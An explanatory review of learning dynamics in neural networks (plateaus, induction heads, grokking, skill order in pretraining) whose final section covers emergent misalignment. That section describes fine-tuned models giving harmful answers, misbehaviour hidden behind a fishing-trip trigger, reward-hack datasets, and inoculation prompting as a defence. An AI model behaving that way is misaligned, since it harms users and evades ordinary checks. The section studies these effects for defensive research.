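Barak and colleagues found that, in ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose gradually during the plateau. This measure looked different when they trained a network on random labels, so it can distinguish a network that is making progress from one that isn't.

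### Single tokens before pairs

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024), the model uses a specific easier rule during the plateau. Each training sequence comes from a different Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The model therefore has to estimate each chain's probabilities from the earlier symbols in the sequence.

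Suppose a sequence of As and Bs begins

B B B A A A B B B B A

The simplest way to predict the next symbol is to count how often each symbol has appeared. There are seven Bs and four As, so B looks more likely, at 64%. A better way is to count what has followed A, the latest symbol, which was A twice and B once. If we add one to each count, which is optimal when all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, A has a probability of 3/5, or 60%. The two rules favour different symbols, so this is a conflict example.

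The model needs two layers to count pairs. In the first, each token attends to the previous token and records which token it was. In the second, the current token attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of itself. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head, and large language models also use it to continue patterns from earlier in a text.

The model first gave every symbol the same probability. It soon began counting single symbols and kept doing so for a long time, with only slight improvement. Then the loss dropped again as the model began to count pairs. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, a larger model went through four stages: equal probabilities, single symbols, pairs and triples.

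Edelman and colleagues then removed the easy solution by generating sequences in which the frequencies of single symbols carried no useful information. Models trained on these sequences learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that the easier rule delayed the harder one. With two symbols, equal frequencies are possible only if A changes to B as often as B changes to A. The new sequences were therefore more regular in other ways, which may have made the pairs themselves easier to learn.

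An analysis of a simplified model supports the first explanation. At the start of training, the gradient pushes the first layer to attend to the current token rather than the previous one, as counting single symbols requires. The second layer begins to take the right form at the first update, and the first layer gets a strong signal to attend to the previous token only after that. The initial push towards the current token is much weaker when single-symbol frequencies are uninformative.

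But removing an easy solution doesn't always help. In the path-star puzzle and the staircase functions, the easier part contained something the model needed for the harder part.

### Why the model stays at a partial solution

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, proved that a model that counts single symbols has almost no gradient towards counting pairs, even though it is far from the best solution.

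The gradient for each weight is the average, over examples, of the prediction error multiplied by how much the prediction would change if that weight changed. If a model already makes the best possible use of the last symbol but ignores the one before it, its predictions are too high for some sequences and too low for others, depending on the ignored symbol. These errors cancel out over all sequences that end in the same symbol.

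A small change in the weights could reduce the loss only if it affected the two kinds of sequence differently. But the head that would read the earlier symbol is switched off, and nothing later in the model uses its output. Every small change therefore affects both kinds in the same way, so the errors on the two kinds cancel and the gradient is zero. In this respect the partial solution is like the saddle points of simpler networks.

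The gradient is exactly zero only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, which is why Varre and colleagues call these solutions "near-stationary". The theorem describes the loss around each partial solution, but not how long a model stays there or what makes it leave.

In one experiment, a small transformer with two heads in its first layer learned sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous two. Both heads began by attending evenly to every symbol. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous symbol, so one of them was redundant. The loss fell again when one head shifted its attention to the symbol before that.

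*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes the same kind of landscape with two numbers, one for how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token and one for how strongly the second layer attends to matches. The loss is nearly flat when both numbers are close to 0 and drops sharply when both are around 1. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) extends the theory to several heads that learn to attend to different past positions, some of which matter more than others.

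### When memorisation is the easy solution

On a small, fixed training set, a network can also reduce its loss easily by memorising the answers. The training loss then falls close to zero while performance on unseen examples stays poor. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) found that, on small mathematical tasks, some networks went from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen examples long after they had fitted the training set. Networks with smaller training sets needed more training before this happened.

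Sparse parity can show either kind of delay. When Barak and colleagues trained on new examples throughout, the training loss itself had a plateau. With a small fixed training set and weight decay, the network fitted the examples first and learned the parity later.

The causes must differ. In the parity case, there is still plenty of loss to remove, and any step that helps the network compute the parity lowers it. In grokking, the network already gets the training examples right, so further changes can barely lower the training loss. Something other than fitting the training data must favour the general solution. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that theories of plateaus in training error don't explain why test performance stays poor once training accuracy is high.

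### Addition on a circle

The best-understood case is addition modulo 113, where 60 + 70 gives 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

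Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and turns each number into an angle. Adding two numbers means turning by one angle and then by the other, and anything past a full turn wraps around automatically. For each possible answer c, the network computes a score from waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each wave peaks at 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1, though, the answer next to it scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five waves count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

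To measure how much of this mechanism existed at each point in training, the researchers removed either the five key waves or everything except those waves, and recalculated the loss. They found three phases. The network first memorised the training pairs. It then gradually built the circular mechanism while its test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy jumped in the third phase, when the network removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the general method it had already learned.

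The network removed those answers because of weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues trained without any such pressure on the weights, grokking didn't occur.

### Why the smaller weights win

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why weight decay favours the general solution. They minimise

cross-entropy loss + (α/2) × (size of the weights)²

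where α sets the strength of weight decay and the size is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. A network that answers every training example correctly can still reduce its cross-entropy by becoming more confident, which takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call one mechanism, or circuit, more efficient than another if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. Gradient descent can then lower the total by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other.

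Memorisation gets less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store more answers, while the general method works for new examples without any change. Suppose that, at a given confidence, memorising adds 0.5 to the squared size of the weights for each example, and the general circuit adds 900 however many examples there are. Memorising then adds 500 for 1,000 examples and 1,500 for 3,000, so the general circuit needs smaller weights once there are more than 1,800 examples. This is the same trade-off as in the description-length account, with the size of the weights in place of bits.

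Grokking needs a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. In a simulation where the network learned both circuits at the same speed, test performance improved along with training performance, without a delay.

Varma and colleagues tested predictions of the theory that didn't follow from earlier accounts. They trained a network on all the addition problems, then continued training it on only a small subset. If the subset was below a critical size, the network went back to memorising and its accuracy on the other problems fell to near zero, which they call ungrokking. As predicted, the critical size didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Of 200 networks trained on sets slightly larger than the critical size, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, which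 they call semi-grokking.

These results strongly support the theory for training with weight decay. But other researchers have seen grokking without it, and Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that something else in gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but more slowly than weight decay does.

Grokking also isn't specific to arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) looked at how training and test losses depend on the size of the weights. They used this relationship to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from mathematical tasks.

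### Newer work on weight decay

Theorists have since proved versions of this account. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes an analysis by Boursier and colleagues in which the gradient of the training loss is at first much stronger than weight decay, so the network quickly fits the data almost as if there were no weight decay. Weight decay then causes most of the change. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result by Musat (2025), in which the network moves among solutions with zero training loss towards the one with the smallest weights.

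Under the assumptions of this kind of theory, the length of the slow stage is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, so doubling the weight decay should halve the delay. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the delay in 384 set-ups on modular arithmetic and found that doubling the weight decay shortened it by only about 36%. Doubling the amount of training data made generalisation about four times as fast, while doubling the width of the network made it only 1.2 times as fast. The fitted formula explains 73% of the variation. It can't hold for very small training sets, because it predicts that the network will always generalise eventually, and Varma and colleagues found a training-set size below which the network doesn't.

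More weight decay helps only up to a point. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, covering 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. Some networks memorised and never generalised, some grokked, some fitted the training data and then forgot it, and the rest never fitted it. In the examples given, compared with the network that grokked, the one that forgot had about ten times as much weight decay and the one that only memorised had about a quarter as much, although their learning rates also differed. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise finds that weight decay acts as a threshold for whether the wave-like structure forms.

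Architecture may affect the speed of grokking less than it seems to. According to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), transformers appear to grok more slowly than MLPs mostly because researchers train the two with different optimisers and regularisation.

Whether weight decay is necessary depends on the model. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* analyses a model in which generalisation can come late without any weight decay, and regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given level of test performance. This agrees with Varma and colleagues' suspicion that weight decay is one of several pressures towards the general solution.

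The general solution may not last, either. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) continued two kinds of training run far beyond the usual stopping point, and test accuracy fell substantially long after the networks had grokked. Adding weight decay made the fall smaller in one of the two, which trained an MLP.

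## In what order do language models acquire abilities during pretraining?

During pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text, the model learns thousands of skills at once from the same text. Few of them are visible in its overall loss, so researchers find out when each one develops by testing the model's checkpoints on either artificial text that contains only simple patterns or small tasks that need one particular skill.

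### From single tokens to longer patterns

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. A model that predicts from 1-grams uses only how common each token is, while one that predicts from 2-grams also uses the previous token.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested when Pythia models begin to predict in each of these ways. They counted how often each token and each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in Pythia's training text, then used the counts to generate two kinds of nonsense text. In the first, tokens occur as often as they do in the training text but are independent of one another. In the second, each token depends only on the one before it. A model that uses only token frequencies makes the best possible predictions on the first kind.

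The models' loss reached its low point on the single-token nonsense first and on the pair nonsense a little later, both between about steps 64 and 256. The loss on both then rose until about step 1,000. After "United", for example, a model that has learned longer patterns of real English predicts "States", which is a bad prediction when neighbouring tokens are unrelated. Later the loss fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer a sequence's statistics from its earlier tokens. In the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the loss was at first about the same at every position in a sequence. After step 8,000, it decreased from the beginning of each pair sequence to the end.

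Counting larger groups of tokens soon becomes impractical, since a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10¹² different triples. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training simplified transformers whose depth limits how many tokens can affect one another jointly. With n layers the limit is 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so two, four and six layers allow groups of up to three, nine and 33 tokens. They used these models to rewrite children's stories, then trained an ordinary transformer on the original stories and tested it on the rewritten ones as it trained.

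This transformer learned to fill in missing words. Its loss on the three-token stories hardly improved after step 10,000, and its loss on the nine-token stories levelled off by about step 30,000. Its loss on the 33-token stories was still improving at step 100,000. A small GPT model, which predicts the next token, learned the stories in the same order, and its loss on the simplest ones levelled off within 500 steps. Unlike n-grams, these groups can contain tokens that aren't next to each other, but the models again learned the smaller patterns first.

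More recent work found the same order in a wide range of models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, tested 1,418 checkpoints of transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. It compared each model's probabilities for words in ordinary sentences with those from 1-grams up to 5-grams. In all three architectures, the match with 1-grams peaked first, then the match with 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. When the three architectures trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards.

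The models keep some of their early habits. Late in training, they still gave common words more probability than the 5-grams could account for, and smaller models stayed closer to the short patterns than larger ones did. Michaelov and colleagues think this order of learning may result from the task of predicting the next word. Their evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the models store n-grams. The Mamba and RWKV models were also all small.

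### Why the total loss looks smooth

A loss curve can look smooth even if the model learns its skills abruptly and at separate times. Suppose the loss consists of 100 equal parts, one for each skill, and the model learns the skills one after another, each within 100 steps. The total loss then falls by 1% of its starting value every 100 steps, so over 10,000 steps the curve is almost a straight line.

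Real skills differ in how common they are. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes theories in which skill frequencies follow a power law, and these also give a smooth loss curve. If the k-th most common skill accounts for a share of the loss proportional to 1/k², and the model learns the most common skills first, then 39% of the loss is left after one skill, 5.8% after ten and 0.6% after 100. Beyond the first few skills, learning ten times as many reduces the remaining loss to about a tenth. By then each new skill lowers the loss too little to be visible on the curve.

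The loss on a single token can also hide sudden changes, because one token may depend on several skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore divides each change in a token's loss among the directions the weights moved in. To a first approximation, each direction's share is the slope of the loss in that direction multiplied by the distance moved. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along each of two directions, where the slopes are −3 and +2. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2, so the token's loss falls by only 0.1.

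They tried this on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, they separated the digits of the answer but not the cases that involved carrying a 1. No group was more than about 51% carries. When they grouped tokens by the divided curves, one group was 97% carries. More than a third of the new groups changed suddenly after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, while none of the original groups did. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

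This is good evidence that a flat curve can hide a lot of learning, at least in small models. But a jump along one direction isn't necessarily a jump in what the model can do. The researchers also left out the roughly half of tokens whose loss rose overall along a direction, so the groups show what a movement improved but not what it made worse. Even a sudden improvement on a whole task can be hard to interpret because, as *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* points out, it may come from one reusable computation or from several partial ones.

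### The same order in different models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 91 tasks to compare the order in which different models acquire skills. Of these tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 were composites that chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

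The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. (The paper counts nine models, but its main comparison has ten.) Liu and colleagues recorded the first checkpoint at which each model reached 80% accuracy on each task, then compared the resulting orders by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models first learned copying and simple cases of working out whom a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change between capital and small letters, then to change word forms, and then to translate. Harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks came last.

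Composite tasks appeared no earlier than either of their parts in 54 of 76 cases, but the other 29% were exceptions. In 19 cases the composite came before one part, and in three it came before both. Those three all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used a whole phrase as input, while the composites started from a single word, so the composites may have been easier than one of their supposed parts.

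Composite abilities would probably appear after their parts even if the model learned the parts independently. Suppose a composite succeeds only when both parts do, and errors in the two are unrelated. When accuracy on each part reaches 80%, accuracy on the composite is only 64%. The composite reaches 80% when the parts reach about 89%, so it appears to emerge later even if the model learns nothing beyond the parts.

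The agreement between models depends on this kind of fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when a model first reached a given fraction of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs of models it was below 0.1. They suggest that the relative threshold is misleading for weak models. If a model never gets above 10% on a task, it reaches half its best accuracy at 5%, which is little evidence that it has learned the task. That seems right, but the fixed threshold can also mislead, because tasks that a model never learned share last place in its order. Two models can therefore agree partly because they fail at the same tasks.

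The researchers also compared the models' hidden states on each task. Tasks with similar hidden states tended to improve at similar times. The researchers used this similarity and the other tasks' learning curves to predict the curve of a composite they had left out. The predictions accounted for 68–84% of the curve's variation on average, depending on the model. The average error grew by 13.5 percentage points when they used only the simple tasks, so composites evidently have something in common that their parts alone don't capture.

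### Which country is larger?

These studies track skills as they appear but don't change the data to find out why. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did both in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?"

A model could answer in at least three ways. It could name the country that appears more often in its training text, which is France, with 211.5 million mentions against Brazil's 67.3 million. It could choose by position in the question, such as by picking the country named first. Or it could compare the areas, which are 0.55 million square kilometres for France and 8.51 million for Brazil. To tell these apart, Chan and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders.

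| Strategy | Answer if France comes first | Answer if Brazil comes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More frequent country | France | France |
| First position | France | Brazil |
| Larger area | Brazil | Brazil |

At each checkpoint, they fitted a logistic regression to the model's answers, whether right or wrong. It gives each question a score:

score = a × log(mentions of first country / mentions of second) + b × log(area of first / area of second) + c

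The predicted probability that the model names the first country is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). With France first, the two base-10 logarithms are 0.50 and −1.19. Putting Brazil first reverses their signs but leaves c unchanged, so c measures any preference for a position.

The researchers measured each strategy's importance by removing its term from the regression and seeing how much worse the regression predicted the model's answers. For example, if the regression predicts 80% of the answers with all three terms and 70% without the mentions term, frequency has an importance of 10 points. They had tried many other features, including population and GDP, and the three terms gave the best fit.

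### Changing the amount of task data

Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million weights for two passes over about a billion tokens of text. Models this small didn't learn to compare the sizes of countries from ordinary text, so the researchers replaced part of that text with sentences that name two countries and state which is larger.

| Share of task data | Task tokens in each pass | Frequency phase | Position phase | Right answer |
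| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | Yes | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.01% | About 100,000 | Yes | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.1% | About 1 million | Yes | Short | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | About 10 million | Yes | None | Within 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was practically the same in all four cases, peaking at step 200 and ending by step 1,000. The position phase shrank as the share of task data grew. At a 1% share, the models went straight from frequency to the right answer.

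The critical density for this model and this length of run therefore lies between 0.01% and 0.1%. Chan and colleagues suggest that below it, learning the task doesn't lower the loss enough to displace the simpler strategies. Another, more basic reason may be that the models saw too few examples. At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, the 0.01% data contain about 5,000 sentences, while there are 23,220 possible pairs of countries.

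The models could also have memorised the answers, because the training sentences covered the same countries as the test. The researchers checked this by training a model with 1% task data but leaving out a random fifth of the pairs. Area became about as important for its answers on those 4,644 pairs as on the others, so the model had learned more than a list of pairs. It may still not have used facts about area from ordinary text, because each country appeared in about 172 of the remaining pairs, which is enough to learn its place in a ranking.

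### Making every country equally common

In ordinary text, a few names are very common and most are rare, a pattern known as a Zipfian distribution. The text used to train the OLMo-2 models mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Frequently mentioned countries tend to be larger (the correlation between log frequency and log size is 0.62), so frequency is a fairly good guide to size.

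With the task data fixed at 0.1%, Chan and colleagues made countries appear roughly equally often in the natural text, in the task sentences or in both. The most common country originally had 6,800 times as many mentions as the rarest. Evening out both kinds of text reduced this to 11 times as many.

The frequency phase was strong whenever the natural text was Zipfian, however the task sentences were distributed. It was much weaker when only the natural text was uniform, and it almost vanished when the task sentences were uniform too. The models learned the comparison earliest and relied on it most when both were uniform, and learned it least well when both were Zipfian. Comparing countries by GDP gave the same pattern.

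When the task was instead to say which of two people was born more recently, the distribution in the task sentences mattered more. The researchers suggest this is because ordinary text rarely mentions most people, so the task sentences made up a larger share of the training data about them. In their sample, the most common person had 9,598 mentions, compared with 165,998 for the most common country.

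Even after the frequency phase, the models trained on Zipfian text did better when the right answer was the more frequent country. Michaelov and colleagues similarly found that a bias towards common words persists.

The experiment shows that the frequencies in the data cause the frequency phase, though Chan and colleagues caution that the two kinds of training text differed in topic as well as in how often they named each country. To make mentions equal, they had to choose different passages, perhaps fewer about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar.

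### The same phases in OLMo-2

The researchers then tested four OLMo-2 models, which had trained on natural text without added task sentences. On the country-area task, all four relied on frequency at the earliest checkpoint and on position later. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights never started comparing areas. The 13B model started after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion.

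| Model | Accuracy at about 400 billion tokens | At about 1 trillion | At the end of the first stage of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 50.5% | 45.9% | 60.9% |
| 7B | 64.2% | 62.3% | 64.7% |
| 13B | 61.9% | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| 32B | 73.1% | 79.8% | 84.5% |

The 1B model was more accurate after 5 billion tokens, at 66.7%, than after 4 trillion. This makes sense if it switched from relying on frequency to relying on position. When every pair appears in both orders, always naming the first country is right exactly half the time, while relying on frequency is right more often.

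Chan and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that each strategy takes more effort to learn than the one before but eventually lowers the loss more. The shift from frequency to position is a problem for this explanation, because it makes the model's answers to the comparisons worse and so can't lower the loss on them. The preference for position is more likely to be a side effect of learning something that helps with other text. One candidate is copying a name from earlier in the text, which also seemed to cause the dip that Dahiya and Blondin found in the Mary and John sentences. Chan and colleagues leave open whether the position phase involves induction heads, the components that continue earlier patterns.

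They extended the test of the 32B model to nine comparisons, including the populations of US states and the founding dates of universities, each with one version asking for the larger item and one asking for the smaller. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the most important feature in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The model was evidently producing the more familiar name rather than using frequency as a clue to size.

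During the position phase, the model could strongly favour one position. After 84 billion tokens, it chose the person who came second in 72.5% of the birth-year pairs. Some comparisons skipped a phase, and on some the model never learned the right method, but the phases that did occur mostly came in the same order.

The first public checkpoints come after several billion tokens, when much of the frequency phase may already be over. Chan and colleagues therefore repeated the first 1,000 steps of the 1B model's training. Frequency was the most important feature by step 200 in seven of the nine comparisons.

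The researchers changed the training data only for the 163-million-weight models, so they have no causal evidence about how data affects larger models. They also tested only one type of question, and other tasks may have different phases or none.

### Grammatical errors that form early

A wrong early preference can also last. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small version of Meta's language model OPT on 100 million words. They tested it on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatically correct, and the model should assign it the higher probability.

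In 34 categories, the model on average favoured the correct sentences both early and late in training. In nine, it favoured the incorrect sentences early and the correct ones late. In the remaining 24, it favoured the incorrect sentences both early and late, although in one of these it favoured the correct ones by the last few checkpoints. No category went from right to wrong. The split between categories the model got right and wrong was mostly settled by about step 6,000 of 30,800.

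Manna and colleagues blame 2-grams. Compare these two sentences:

- Patrick is irritating to talk to.
- Patrick is about to talk to.

The second sentence is wrong because nothing follows the final "to". To detect this, a model has to connect the end of the sentence with a word near the beginning. But "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a model that uses only neighbouring words assigns the wrong sentence a far higher probability. The researchers hypothesise that if 2-gram frequencies strongly favour the wrong sentence while the model depends on them, the model learns to expect it, and later training corrects this only slowly.

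The researchers set aside categories with very small differences or badly matched sentences. In one of these, the correct sentences used rare verbs such as "salute" and the incorrect ones used common phrases such as "gone to". Among the remaining categories, the model had been wrong from the start in 14 and right from the start in 30. Short patterns such as 2-grams seemed to favour the incorrect sentences in 12 of the 14 and the correct sentences in all 30.

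This is suggestive, but the researchers made these judgements by inspecting the sentences when they already knew how the model had done. They had not yet tested the hypothesis with a 2-gram model built from the same training text. They did find a more direct sign that the model relies on neighbouring words. The model tended to accept incorrect questions like "Which did Ana read books?", where "read books" looks fine by itself. When the noun was singular, as in "read book", the error was visible from the neighbouring words, and the model strongly favoured the correct version.

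It is less clear that the model was stuck. It scored below every other system in the comparison, including one that used only 5-grams, so it may just have had too little training to learn rules that connect distant words. To show that the early preference slowed its learning, someone would have to remove the misleading word pairs from the training text and see whether the model learned the rule sooner.

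### Do the later skills wait?

The later skills may have waited for the earlier ones, as in the domino effect, or may only have been slower to learn.

Rende and colleagues found that their simplified transformers learned relations between pairs of tokens before relations among larger groups. In a two-layer model, the second layer can learn pairwise relations by itself, but learning relations among larger groups requires both layers. The first layer's gradient is proportional to the second layer's weights, so if all the weights start near zero, the first layer can barely change until the second layer's weights have grown. The researchers also trained a three-layer version on artificial data in which tokens interacted in groups of four. Its loss plateaued at the level of the best possible pair model, then at the level of the best three-token model, before falling to the minimum.

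The loss of the GPT model trained on real stories fell in a single smooth curve, with no such pauses. The model improved on the simple and complex patterns together before the simple ones levelled off. It may have learned everything at once at different speeds, but this doesn't rule out waiting, because many small delays could also add up to a smooth curve.

The strongest evidence about language models comes from Chan and colleagues' changes to their training data. The models with 1% task data learned to compare countries without going through a position phase, so that phase isn't necessary. The frequency phase doesn't seem necessary either, since the models learned soonest when it had almost disappeared. With a staircase function, by contrast, the network has to learn the easier terms to reach the harder ones.

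The faster learning on uniform data is consistent with frequency competing with the comparison or suppressing it. But equalizing mentions also gave the models more text about rare countries, which could have helped them learn those countries' areas even without competition. A cleaner experiment would keep the natural text and choose task sentences in which the more frequent country is the right answer only half the time.

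The OLMo-2 results also don't show whether the smaller models could have learned the comparison with more training. The 13B model needed about two and a half times as much text as the 32B model. The 7B model may have been too small for the task, or it may have needed more than the 3.9 trillion tokens it had seen by its last checkpoint.

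## Does the same thing happen in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

A network that starts from random weights has to build every solution it uses. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from a language model that already has thousands of skills and can imitate many kinds of writer, which changes what is easy to learn. A small change in the weights may bring out something the model can already do, even if this changes its behaviour far more than the training data require.

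Developers train these models further in two main ways. In fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, usually with the same cross-entropy loss as before. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

### One bad habit or a bad character?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming answers that contained hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers on other subjects, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. This is known as emergent misalignment, and other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical, legal and security advice.

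Suppose every training example is a bad answer to a medical question. The model can fit the examples by giving bad advice only about medicine (the narrow solution) or about everything (the general solution), and no training example distinguishes the two. The general solution may well be easier to learn. The model has already seen plenty of text by careless or malicious people, so it only has to write like them more often. For the narrow solution, it also has to learn to do this only when the topic is medicine.

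Turner, Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that a very small change to a model's weights can cause emergent misalignment. They produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights by training rank-1 adapters in only a few layers. A rank-1 adapter adds the product of one column of numbers and one row to a weight matrix, so it can change a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix using 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

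*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises a later comparison by Soligo and colleagues (2026), which found that the general solution was more stable and needed a smaller change in the weights, measured by its norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Soligo and colleagues could suppress general misalignment by penalising the model for drifting from its original predictions, but the misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty.

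A smaller change in the weights doesn't necessarily take less time to learn, because speed also depends on the gradient. These measures therefore explain why training might favour the general solution, but they don't show that the model learns it first.

Kaczér and colleagues ran their own tests on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on 5,400 examples of bad medical advice. They ran each method once.

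| Training method | General questions | Medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad advice only | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 5% ordinary examples mixed in | 1.5% | 52.4% |

Mixing in about 270 ordinary examples was enough to prevent most of the general misalignment without weakening the narrow behaviour. The model could therefore learn the narrow solution. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than the original model did, so these served as conflict examples for the general solution.

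The penalty was less selective because it discouraged any large change, including the change in medical answers. It also interfered with a harmless task in which symbols such as + and × swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the versions with swapped symbols, but training with the penalty reached at most 1%.

Forgetting safety training is probably not the main cause of emergent misalignment here. Any fine-tuning might cause such forgetting, but fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields led to misaligned answers on at most 0.33% of general questions.

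Standard questions can also miss some of what a model has learned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous. All the poisonous ones were for fish or seafood. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

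Because of the safe recipes, the model could not fit the data by behaving badly everywhere, but it still learned something much broader than how to write bad fish recipes. This fits the idea that training finds the easiest solution the data allow. But like the tests by Kaczér and colleagues, this result shows which solution the finished model used, not which one developed first.

### Inoculation prompting

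Inoculation prompting uses the same loss of signal that causes gradient starvation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and left it out at test time, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the added instruction was to use capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but rarely used capitals.

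They explain this by saying that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Suppose the original model would start an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. Under cross-entropy loss, the instruction then reduces the weight of a Spanish example in the gradient from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capitals any more likely, so the signal for learning them stays strong.

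The method also worked when the two habits occurred in different examples. Tan and colleagues trained a model on a set of answers, half of them in Spanish and half in French, and it used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the instruction only to the Spanish answers, the model reliably answered in French.

In tests of emergent misalignment, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misaligned answers afterwards. This held for datasets of insecure code, reward hacks and even odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

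A training prompt that mentioned the flaws in the code prevented emergent misalignment, but a similar prompt that didn't mention them failed to. If the model were just learning to behave badly only when it saw the training prompt, any distinctive prompt should have worked. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching test with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

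If the explanation is right, instructions that bring out the trait more strongly should do more to prevent the model from learning it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a study by Wichers and colleagues (2025) that found this correlation. It also found that instructions meant to produce harmful advice often didn't, possibly because the original model refused. This may be partly why inoculation worked less well for Kaczér and colleagues, whose 7-billion-weight model still gave misaligned answers to 9.8% of general questions after training on bad medical advice.

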